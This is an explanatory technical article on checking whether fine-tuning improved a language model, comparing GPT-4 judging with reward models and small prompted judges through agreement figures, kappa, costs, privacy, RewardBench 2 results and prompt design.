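# Evaluating Fine-Tuned Language Models with Reward Models and Small Judge Models Instead of GPT-4

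## The task: finding out whether fine-tuning improved a model's answers

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work, such as answering a company's customers or summarising legal documents. After the training, someone has to check whether the model's answers improved. This is easy when each question has one right answer, because a program can compare the model's answers with the correct ones and count the matches. That method does not work for open-ended questions, since two good replies to the same complaint may have hardly a phrase in common.

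Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer, one prepared as a standard. If the reference is "Your refund will arrive within five days", the answer "Your refund will not arrive within five days" scores very well despite contradicting it, while a correct answer in different words scores badly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. They also showed that a multiple-choice exam can reveal little about the effects of fine-tuning. When they trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on about 3,000 conversations, its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its grade for open-ended answers, given by OpenAI's GPT-4 on a ten-point scale, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. They thought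 that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 (and, approximately, people) prefer. This is an improvement of a kind, although the model learned little else.

The fine-tuned model in such an exercise is the model under test. Any second model that scores or compares its outputs is an evaluator.

### How GPT-4 became the default judge

Human evaluation is the natural standard for open-ended answers, but it is slow and expensive. In spring 2023, several research groups instead used GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. A language model that reads one or two outputs and writes a verdict or a score is called a judge.

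Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test this idea. It has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. For example, one question is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions. GPT-4 then judged the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

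A judge can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie (pairwise comparison), or it can grade one answer by itself (pointwise scoring). Pairwise comparison detects smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring is cheaper, but the grades tend to shift when the judge changes. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps most on questions that have a correct answer. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

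Using GPT-4 as a judge became respectable because GPT-4 agreed with human labellers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on 85% of pairs, and two human labellers agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so someone comparing a fine-tuned model with last month's version should expect agreement near the bottom of that range.

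*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result at about the same time. It combined 805 instructions from five public test sets and measured each model's win rate against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins, with ties counting as half. The evaluator, a pool of 13 prompts to OpenAI's models, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

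*AlpacaEval*, the public tool that grew out of this work, replaced the pool with one GPT-4 prompt. Later versions also correct the win rate for answer length. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 69.2% of examples, compared with 65.7% for a single person. Judging 1,000 examples cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes with GPT-4, compared with $300 and ten hours with people. GPT-4 matched the majority more often than a single person did largely because it was more consistent. AlpacaEval reports a variance, meaning how often a verdict differs from the judge's usual verdict, of 14.6% for GPT-4 and 34.3% for people. But GPT-4's usual verdict still differed from the usual human verdict in 28.4% of cases, and repeating the judgments doesn't reduce that disagreement.

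*AlpacaEval*'s documentation recommends the tool for quick checks during development and advises against it for decisions such as whether to release a model. One result from Dubois and colleagues illustrates why. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples and on 52,000. People gave the 10,000-example version the higher win rate, 44.3% to 40.7%, but the automatic evaluator scored the 52,000-example version higher, 39.2% to 36.7%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so neither gap is conclusive, and the researchers did not count the disagreement as a serious mistake. It still matters because most fine-tuners need to compare two versions of one model.

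### What an agreement figure is worth

Raw agreement flatters an evaluator when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of outputs, and each accepts 80% of them. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the outputs and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each accepts half the outputs instead, chance agreement falls to 0.5, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

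Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of only 0.48 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties are a likelier explanation. The 85% is accurate but covers only pairs on which both sides had a clear preference, while the kappa seems to include ties as well. The 2023 agreement figure that includes ties, 66%, gives a kappa of 0.49 when chance agreement is one third.

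Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted judge models faster than they checked them, and that the early checks relied on inconsistent human verdicts, which limits what agreement with those verdicts can prove. This criticism is fair, but it supports collecting better human labels rather than returning to word counts.

### Strong judges in late 2026, and the reasons to avoid them

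GPT-4 is now several generations old. A team that wants the strongest hosted judge in December 2026 would look at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April, before any of these came out, but their results for earlier models show that a newer judge helps a great deal when the verdict depends on getting the facts or the mathematics right, and hardly at all when it depends on taste. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preference, GPT-4o from 2024 reached a kappa of 0.451 and GPT-5.4 from 2026 reached 0.457. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have an objectively correct verdict, GPT-4o scored 0.309, GPT-5.4 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.875.

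Cost is the usual reason for using a judge other than GPT-4. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives the cost as the number of outputs times the price of one verdict, which is prompt length times the input price plus verdict length times the output price. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry lists the same prices for OpenAI's model, and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

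If a team has fine-tuned a model to answer customers' questions and wants verdicts on 5,000 of its outputs, with 1,500 tokens per prompt and 300 per verdict, the run costs $120 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Half of that is for input and half for output. Few teams would build a substitute to save $120. But current models reason before they answer, and the provider bills the reasoning as output. Astra users cannot switch it off. At 2,000 output tokens per verdict, the same run costs $460. Teams also rarely evaluate only once, and scoring 20 training checkpoints this way costs $9,200. Batch processing halves the bill for Astra and Gemini users who can wait, and Gemini's bill is half as large to begin with. Norman and colleagues list Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, at $0.20 per million input tokens, which puts the input for one run at $1.50.

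Privacy matters more than money to some teams. Using a hosted judge means sending it the prompts as well as the outputs, and the prompts may contain customers' messages or patients' records. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange for zero retention. Google uses content from its free tier, but not its paid tier, to improve its products. Contracts can resolve much of the privacy concern, but running the evaluator on the team's own hardware resolves it without a contract.

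Scores from different dates are comparable only if the judge stays the same. As Laddha and colleagues point out, a provider can change the version behind a model's name without notice, so a score that rises between March and June may reflect a new judge and not a better model under test. Fixing a dated version helps only until the provider retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-turbo. The *alpaca eval* documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, still uses gpt-4-1106-preview as the default judge. After the shutdown, nobody can use OpenAI's service to score a new model with the same judge as an older table of results. An open model can remain the same judge because its weights do not change once downloaded.

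### Three substitutes

A reward model outputs a single number for each answer and no text. Developers train it on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a person preferred, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. They normally use it to guide the training of another model. Dubois and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a language model as a classifier on such pairs, then trained other models to get higher scores from it. A team can instead use a reward model to score finished outputs.

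A small judge is a judge of up to about 14 billion parameters that a team can run on its own hardware, often a single graphics processor. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model with a good prompt. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the 2023 studies of GPT-4 do not establish that smaller local models judge as reliably. Results since then are uneven. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models and found that the best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, gave the correct verdict 89.55% of the time when it checked answers against a reference, but came ninth at grading MT-Bench conversations.

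A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on examples of evaluations so that it specializes in grading. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a 13-billion-parameter model and reported promising early results. JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 are well-known later examples, in sizes from 7 billion parameters upward. The skill these models learn from one collection of gradings may not carry over to a team's own task.

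### A judge that reports 66% when the truth is 60%

Published agreement figures for any evaluator come from other people's prompts, so the team needs some hand labels of its own. A hand label is a person's verdict on an output, which the evaluator should match. Labeling 200 of the team's 5,000 outputs as acceptable or unacceptable would cost $60 at the crowdworker rate in *AlpacaEval*, and more with experts.

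Two rates describe an evaluator's errors on such verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that it accepts, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that it rejects. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that 60% of the outputs are truly acceptable, which the team does not know.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
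| Truly acceptable | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Truly unacceptable | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,300 | 1,700 | 5,000 |

The judge accepts 3,300 of 5,000 outputs, or 66%. It agrees with the truth on 4,100 outputs, or 82%, for a kappa of about 0.62, which is respectable by the standards above. Its acceptance rate is still six points too high because it accepts 600 bad outputs and rejects only 300 good ones. Adding more outputs would not help, since the judge would still accept 66% of 50,000.

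The team wants to know how much fine-tuning changed the answers, and the judge's errors can shrink that change or create a false one. Suppose 50% of the outputs were acceptable before fine-tuning and 60% are acceptable now. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge would have reported 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% before and would report 66% now, so a true gain of ten points appears as six. That is tolerable because the direction is right, but this result holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on both versions. Suppose instead that fine-tuning only made the bad answers more polished, so that specificity on the new outputs fell to 0.6. The judge would then report 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, a gain of five points when the true gain was zero.

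## Scoring outputs with a reward model

A reward model is the fastest of the three cheaper evaluators. The conclusions a team can draw from its scores depend on how the model was trained.

### How preference pairs become a score

In each training pair, one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". People supply some of these labels, but language models now supply many of them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2*, and one of their two collections of pairs has 270,000 labels from GPT-4o. A team that picks a reward model to avoid GPT judges may therefore get a smaller model trained to imitate one.

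Developers make a reward model by replacing the last step of an ordinary language model. That step normally turns the model's internal representation of a text into a prediction of the next token. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that uses the representation at the end of the answer, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. The new step multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

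To learn the weights, developers need a rule that connects scores with verdicts. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by reducing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

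loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

In an example from Huo and colleagues, a short answer to the question of what mitochondria do correctly says that they generate energy, and a longer answer wrongly says that they make proteins. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores the short answer 1.23 and the long one −0.92. The difference of 2.15 implies a 90% chance that a person prefers the short answer. If the recorded preference is for the short answer, the loss is only 0.11 and training changes little. If it were for the long answer, the loss would be 2.26, and training would raise the long answer's score and lower the short answer's.

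The training pairs determine what a reward model's score measures. Malik and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the GPT-4o verdicts and another on 80,000 pairs that the developer Skywork had selected from existing collections. On a test where guessing gets 25%, the model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts picked the factually accurate answer 75.4% of the time, against 62.5% for the one trained on Skywork's pairs. The Skywork-trained model was better at picking the answer that stayed on topic, with 92.3% against 76.2%.

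### Why a score of 2 means nothing by itself

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Training therefore gives zero no special meaning, and a positive score does not mean the answer is good. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) attached several scoring heads to one model and needed the heads to agree on a scale. They added a loss term that keeps scores near zero, because otherwise each head's scores could shift by a different constant.

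The scale of the scores is also unreliable. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores still lowers the loss, so longer training can spread the scores further apart without changing any ranking. Malik and colleagues note that score ranges differ widely between reward models, and they converted scores to ranks before comparing several models' scores for the same answers.

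Comparing raw scores across prompts is also risky. Both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A reward model could score all answers to refund questions around 4 and all answers to complaints around −1, and still fit its training data perfectly. These offsets are probably not wholly arbitrary, because one set of weights handles all prompts, but the loss doesn't correct them. If the team with 5,000 outputs sorts them by score, the bottom 500 may be its worst answers or may just be answers to one kind of question.

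For the same reason, someone must choose a cut-off before a reward model's scores can give a percentage of acceptable outputs, such as 66%. The team could use its 200 hand labels to choose one. A higher cut-off rejects more of the bad outputs and more of the good ones, which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. But one cut-off for all prompts is crude if scores are offset by a different amount for each kind of prompt. Some developers avoid part of the problem by training the model to reproduce grades that people gave to single answers, as *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) did, which puts its scores on the same scale as the grades.

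### Mean reward and win rate

The offsets cancel when both answers respond to the same prompt, so this is the comparison to build an evaluation on. The team runs the old and the new version of its model on the same prompts, scores both sets of answers with one reward model, and subtracts. It can then average the differences, or count how often the new version scores higher, and the results can point in opposite directions. Here are four prompts:

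| Prompt | New score minus old | Higher score | Bradley–Terry chance that the new answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | New | 55% |
| 2 | +0.3 | New | 57% |
| 3 | +0.1 | New | 52% |
| 4 | −3.0 | Old | 5% |
| Summary | Mean −0.6 | Win rate 75% | Mean 42% |

The new version wins three of the four comparisons but has the lower mean reward. The win rate counts a lead of 0.1 as a full win, although it is close to a coin flip, while a large gap on one prompt can outweigh the other three in the mean. Averaging the Bradley–Terry probabilities is a reasonable compromise because a near-tie contributes about 0.5 and no single answer can dominate. However, this average depends on the scale of the rewards, which training may have stretched.

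If the new version's answer to the fourth prompt promised a refund that the company does not offer, the mean better reflects what the team cares about. If the answer was good but had an unusual layout, the win rate does. The scores cannot distinguish these cases, so someone should read the outputs with the largest drops in score, perhaps the worst 50 of 5,000, before the team reports either figure.

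Reward models almost never produce exact ties because their scores have many decimal places, whereas Malik and colleagues found that judges grading on a ten-point scale often gave several answers the same grade. A reward model will usually score one answer higher even when two are equally good, so a win rate built on such comparisons is partly noise.

### How reward models rank on RewardBench 2

By early 2025, the best reward models scored 95% or more on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. Malik and colleagues then built a harder test, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones and earns a point if the right answer gets the highest score, so random scoring gets 25%.

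The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. An evaluator does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

The best evaluator in the 2025 ranking was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It beat much larger hosted models that the researchers prompted as judges:

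| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
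| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The average weights all domains equally, and Skywork's lead over Gemini comes mostly from Focus. The researchers made the wrong answers in that domain by rewriting the prompt so that a model would answer a slightly different question. A team whose fine-tuned model rarely strays off topic gains little from an evaluator that is good at detecting off-topic answers. Gemini leads by 12 points in mathematics, a difference that chance would seldom produce with 183 prompts. The 4-point difference on precise instructions could easily be chance. The hosted models may also have lost some points on Safety because their providers' filters blocked requests.

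Small differences in benchmark scores are no reason to choose one reward model over another. When Melikidze and colleagues trained one reward model five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for its RewardBench 2 average and 7.2 points for its Ties score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are now old models. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports newer scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 on RewardBench 2 with a plain judging prompt and 85.0 as an agent that could look up rubrics and checklists and run code to check answers. Skywork's reward model, with less than a third as many parameters, scored 84.1, still higher than Qwen with the plain prompt.

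On JudgeBench, where each verdict is objectively right or wrong, Chen and colleagues list Skywork's model at 80.0% and the prompted Qwen at 80.8%. If both verdicts are equally common, 80% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.6, which is about the same as the 0.606 Norman and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 and far below the 0.875 they measured for Claude Opus 4.6. So a good 8-billion-parameter reward model is still competitive with larger open judges, but the 2025 ranking is no evidence that it beats the best hosted judges of late 2026.

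Skywork's model is weakest at judging how well answers follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which compares an evaluator's ranking of several answers with the correct ranking by how well they follow instructions. It uses Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Skywork's model scored 0.133 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513. If there are no ties, Skywork's model put about 57% of pairs in the right order and Gemini 76%. Prompting a large model can also give poor results, as the older Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.048 overall. When the instructions came from a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), Skywork's correlation was only 0.039. For a customer-service team, whose system prompt may contain most of its requirements, that result matters more than the 84.1.

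### What a high rank predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how well a reward model performs best-of-N selection, which means drawing several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

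This is good evidence for evaluation, because choosing among finished answers to one prompt is nearly the same task as comparing two versions of a model. However, the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a strong correlation over such a range does not help much in choosing between one that scores 84 and one that scores 81. The researchers also deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice hardly mattered. Two versions of a good fine-tuned model may be just as hard to tell apart.

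The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get higher scores from a reward model. Malik and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, starting each time from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to 60.2. The reward model that made the best choices in best-of-N selection scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the average to only 54.5.

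The researchers attribute this to a mismatch. The reward models that performed poorly either did not share a parent model with the model being trained or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. A team that only wants to score finished outputs can mostly disregard this result, but a team that also plans to train on the scores should take it into account and measure the outcome with a different evaluator.

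Melikidze and colleagues had a similar experience when labeling preference pairs to fine-tune other models. They first used the scores of Skywork's top-ranked reward model, but the models trained on those labels were significantly worse. They then switched to a prompted judge, Qwen 3 235B, which graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. That judge averaged 74.4 on RewardBench 2, ten points below the reward model it replaced.

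This is a brief report of early experiments, without figures, and its judge has 235 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence for small judges. Still, like the reinforcement-learning results, it suggests that a lead on the benchmark may not carry over to a new task.

### How rewording changes the scores

Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes as well as what it writes, so an evaluator should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Wu and colleagues tested this by altering items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. The alterations ranged from natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to strange ones, such as putting ten quotation marks at each end of the text. They tested seven leading reward models and three language models prompted to judge which of two answers is better. All of them lost accuracy, in many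 cases falling below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The judges were as fragile as the reward models, so this weakness is not a reason to switch from one to the other.

In the original test's mathematics items, every correct solution put its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one put it under a heading that read "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of their apparent mathematical skill had been recognition of the layout.

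The size of the problem depends on the kind of change. A standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained lost 9 to 21 percentage points across all alterations, depending on the subject, and 5 to 12 points from paraphrasing alone. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning, so part of that loss could be justified.

Developers can partly fix this problem. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the square of the difference between an answer's score and its paraphrase's score. On ordinary conversations, the penalty raised accuracy on altered items from 78.3% to 82.6% but lowered it on unaltered items from 93.6% to 90.5%, so the average loss of accuracy from alteration fell from 15.3 points to 7.9. The penalty also helped with alterations the model had not seen in training.

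Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the raw scores drastically even where the ranking held, which is a reason to trust mean reward less than win rate. A team that uses someone else's reward model can at least measure the effect by paraphrasing 100 outputs of the old version, checking that the meaning hasn't changed, and scoring them again. If paraphrasing typically moves a score by 0.4, a difference of less than 0.4 between two versions is best treated as a tie. In the example with four prompts, the leads of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 would all become ties, and the new version's win rate would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Paraphrasing will not expose every such weakness, and many reward models also favour longer answers.

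### No place for criteria, no reasons for the score

A judge's prompt can include the company's rules, but a standard reward model has no place for them because it was trained only on prompts and answers. It scores quality by whatever its training pairs had in common. Adding extra material to the prompt is a poor workaround. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a user's profile to the input made standard reward models less accurate, because their training data contained no such input.

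The same study tested how well evaluators do when they don't know the criteria. Ma and colleagues built pairs of answers that were both accurate and helpful, but only one met the particular needs of the person who asked. Human checkers confirmed the contrast. On a five-point scale for those needs, the chosen answers averaged above 4.8 and the rejected ones below 1.5. Without the users' profiles, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 76%, also without the profiles. Judging general quality therefore helps somewhat with specific requirements, but even the best judge got at least 24% of the pairs wrong.

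A team could in principle train a reward model on its own preferences. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is affordable, but preference pairs are harder to get. When Ma and colleagues trained a plain Bradley–Terry model on their personalised data, it reached only 58% to 61%, worse than Skywork's model without training on that data. They had just one question per user, so a company with a single consistent policy might do better.

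Reward models don't give reasons for their scores, which makes errors hard to diagnose. In the mitochondria example, the answer with the higher score was both correct and short, and we can't tell from the score of 1.23 which quality earned it. Huo and colleagues froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to predict separate qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness, from its internal representation. The classifiers' accuracy varied. With UltraRM-13B, the classifier told harmful answers from harmless ones only 54.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary chat model of the same size. A high score from UltraRM-13B is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe. Few fine-tuning teams will run this kind of analysis, so in practice most will have to read outputs and guess at the reasons.

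### When a reward model is the right choice

The main advantage of a reward model is speed. Malik and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model scores RewardBench 2, which has more than 7,000 answers, in about eight minutes on Nvidia H100 hardware. At that rate, scoring the team's 5,000 outputs would take five or six minutes. Scoring 20 training checkpoints would take less than two hours and avoid the $9,200 bill for a hosted judge. A reward model is also as private and stable as any other evaluator that runs on the team's own hardware. Because it reads one answer at a time, the order of the answers cannot influence the score.

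These advantages matter most when a team has many outputs to compare, the versions have answered the same prompts, and "better" has roughly its usual meaning of accurate, relevant and helpful. Choosing among training checkpoints fits these conditions well. A mistake there does little harm, because the team can score all 20 with a reward model, keep the best three, and use hand labels or a slower judge on those.

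A reward model is the wrong choice when the team needs to know what share of answers is acceptable, or when acceptability depends on the company's own rules or on exact instructions. For mathematics, a program that checks the result is better, or a strong judge if no such program exists. If the team wants to know why the new version got worse, a judge that explains its verdict in writing at least gives a reason the team can check.

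## Prompting a small general-purpose model as the judge

A general-purpose model needs no further training to act as a judge. The team downloads one, writes a prompt that describes a good answer, and reads the verdict from the model's output.

### How well small models judge

The most detailed evidence comes from SLMJURY, which Laddha and colleagues published in June 2026. They tested 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families as judges on ten benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks have right and wrong answers, with 32,412 questions on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Two language models, one of them also a judge, each answered every question, producing 64,824 answers. Each judge marked every answer correct or incorrect, and a program determined the correct verdicts by comparing final answers.

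Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.55% of the time. Qwen3-14B scored 89.51%, and Phi-4-mini reached 88.22% with only 3.8 billion parameters. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 68%, because that share of the answers was correct. Phi-4's kappa comes to roughly 0.75.

However, the prompt gave the judge the correct answer, so the judge only had to decide whether the answer being evaluated matched it. That is much easier than deciding whether a reply to an angry customer is good. Laddha and colleagues left judging without a reference answer for later work, so the 89.55% figure doesn't show how well Phi-4 would do at that task.

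The figure may be too low for the matching task itself. About 60% of Phi-4's errors come from one benchmark, HellaSwag, in which the student model picks the most sensible continuation of a text from four options. The low scores there look more like the result of a fault in the answer key than of poor judging, for example if the program often misread which option the student had picked. Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, with and without written reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the task demands, but a judge that has the correct option in its prompt hardly needs common sense.

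On the other two benchmarks, the judges had to give grades from 1 to 5, and they did less well. On SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries of news articles graded by human experts, Phi-4 again came first, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' grades. It was better at grading coherence (0.62) than fluency (0.42). On MT-Bench, Phi-4 fell to ninth place with a correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, led with 0.57.

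Phi-4's ninth place on MT-Bench is weaker evidence than it looks because the reference grades came from two large language models, not people, and covered only 80 conversations. Phi-4 ranked first on the benchmark that used human judgments as the reference. Still, a correlation of 0.52 is only moderate. It is enough for comparing averages over thousands of outputs, but not for trusting individual grades.

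### Pairwise or pointwise, and by what criteria

A team that wants to know the share of acceptable outputs needs pointwise judging, in which the judge reads one output at a time. For choosing between two versions, pairwise comparison is usually better. Commey (2026) notes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that human raters often agree more on pairs than on absolute grades. A pairwise judge has to see each pair in both orders, because the order can change the verdict, and this doubles the number of calls.

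For pointwise judging with a small model, a pass-or-fail verdict is safer than a score on a scale. In the MT-Bench test, Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the large models 70% of the time on whether a conversation deserved at least a 4, but its rank correlation with them was 0.02. It gave nearly every conversation a similar grade, and it agreed with the large models that often because most of the conversations were good.

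The rubric, or list of criteria in the prompt, should name things that a reader can check, such as whether the reply states the correct refund period, rather than "high quality". *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers some support for this. On questions about real-world culture, five large judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other when the criterion was task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics.

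The tone of the instructions also matters, mainly for weaker judges. When Laddha and colleagues told the judge in a system prompt to be a supportive teacher and give partial credit, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A prompt that demanded strictness lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned before giving its verdict. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points across all six such prompts when it gave short verdicts. This is a good reason to prefer a 14-billion-parameter judge if the hardware allows it.

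Adding harmless-sounding advice to a prompt can also make a model perform worse. When Commey appended generic rules to a prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model passed 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26. It was answering questions from source documents rather than judging, but a judge could be affected in the same way because it is the same kind of model following the same kind of instructions. The team should therefore rerun the judge on its hand-labelled sample after every change to the judge's prompt.

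### Giving the judge a reference answer

A good reference answer probably helps a small judge more than any other addition to the prompt. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of open-ended answers that people had compared. With a plain prompt, the judges agreed with the human preference 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference answer written by GPT-4o, with little guidance on how to use it, raised this only to 74.0%.

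Accuracy rose to 79.1% when the prompt also told the judge to check the facts against the reference, see how closely each answer matches it, and mark down material that it does not contain. A carefully written prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so careful wording alone explains little of the gain.

A strong hosted model can write the references for the test prompts. This costs about as much as one run of a strong judge, but the team can reuse the references for every later version of its model. The method works well for questions with a fairly settled answer, such as most customer service questions, but poorly for creative writing, because a good poem need not resemble the reference poem.

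A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that this happens often. Its experiments used swapped references on factual questions, but a company with an unusual policy could run into the same problem. If most shops allow 30 days for returns and the company allows 45, the judge may reject a reply that correctly says 45. The team can check for this by changing the key fact in 20 references and counting how many verdicts change.

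### Short verdict or written reasoning

A judge can answer in one word or reason in writing before it decides. Laddha and colleagues ran 13 of their judges both ways, with a limit of 10 tokens for the short verdict and 8,192 for the reasoned one. Neither won overall:

| Judge | Task | Short verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 71.4% | 94.6% |
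| Qwen2.5-7B | All eight benchmarks | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Phi-4 | All eight benchmarks | 89.6% | 87.2% |
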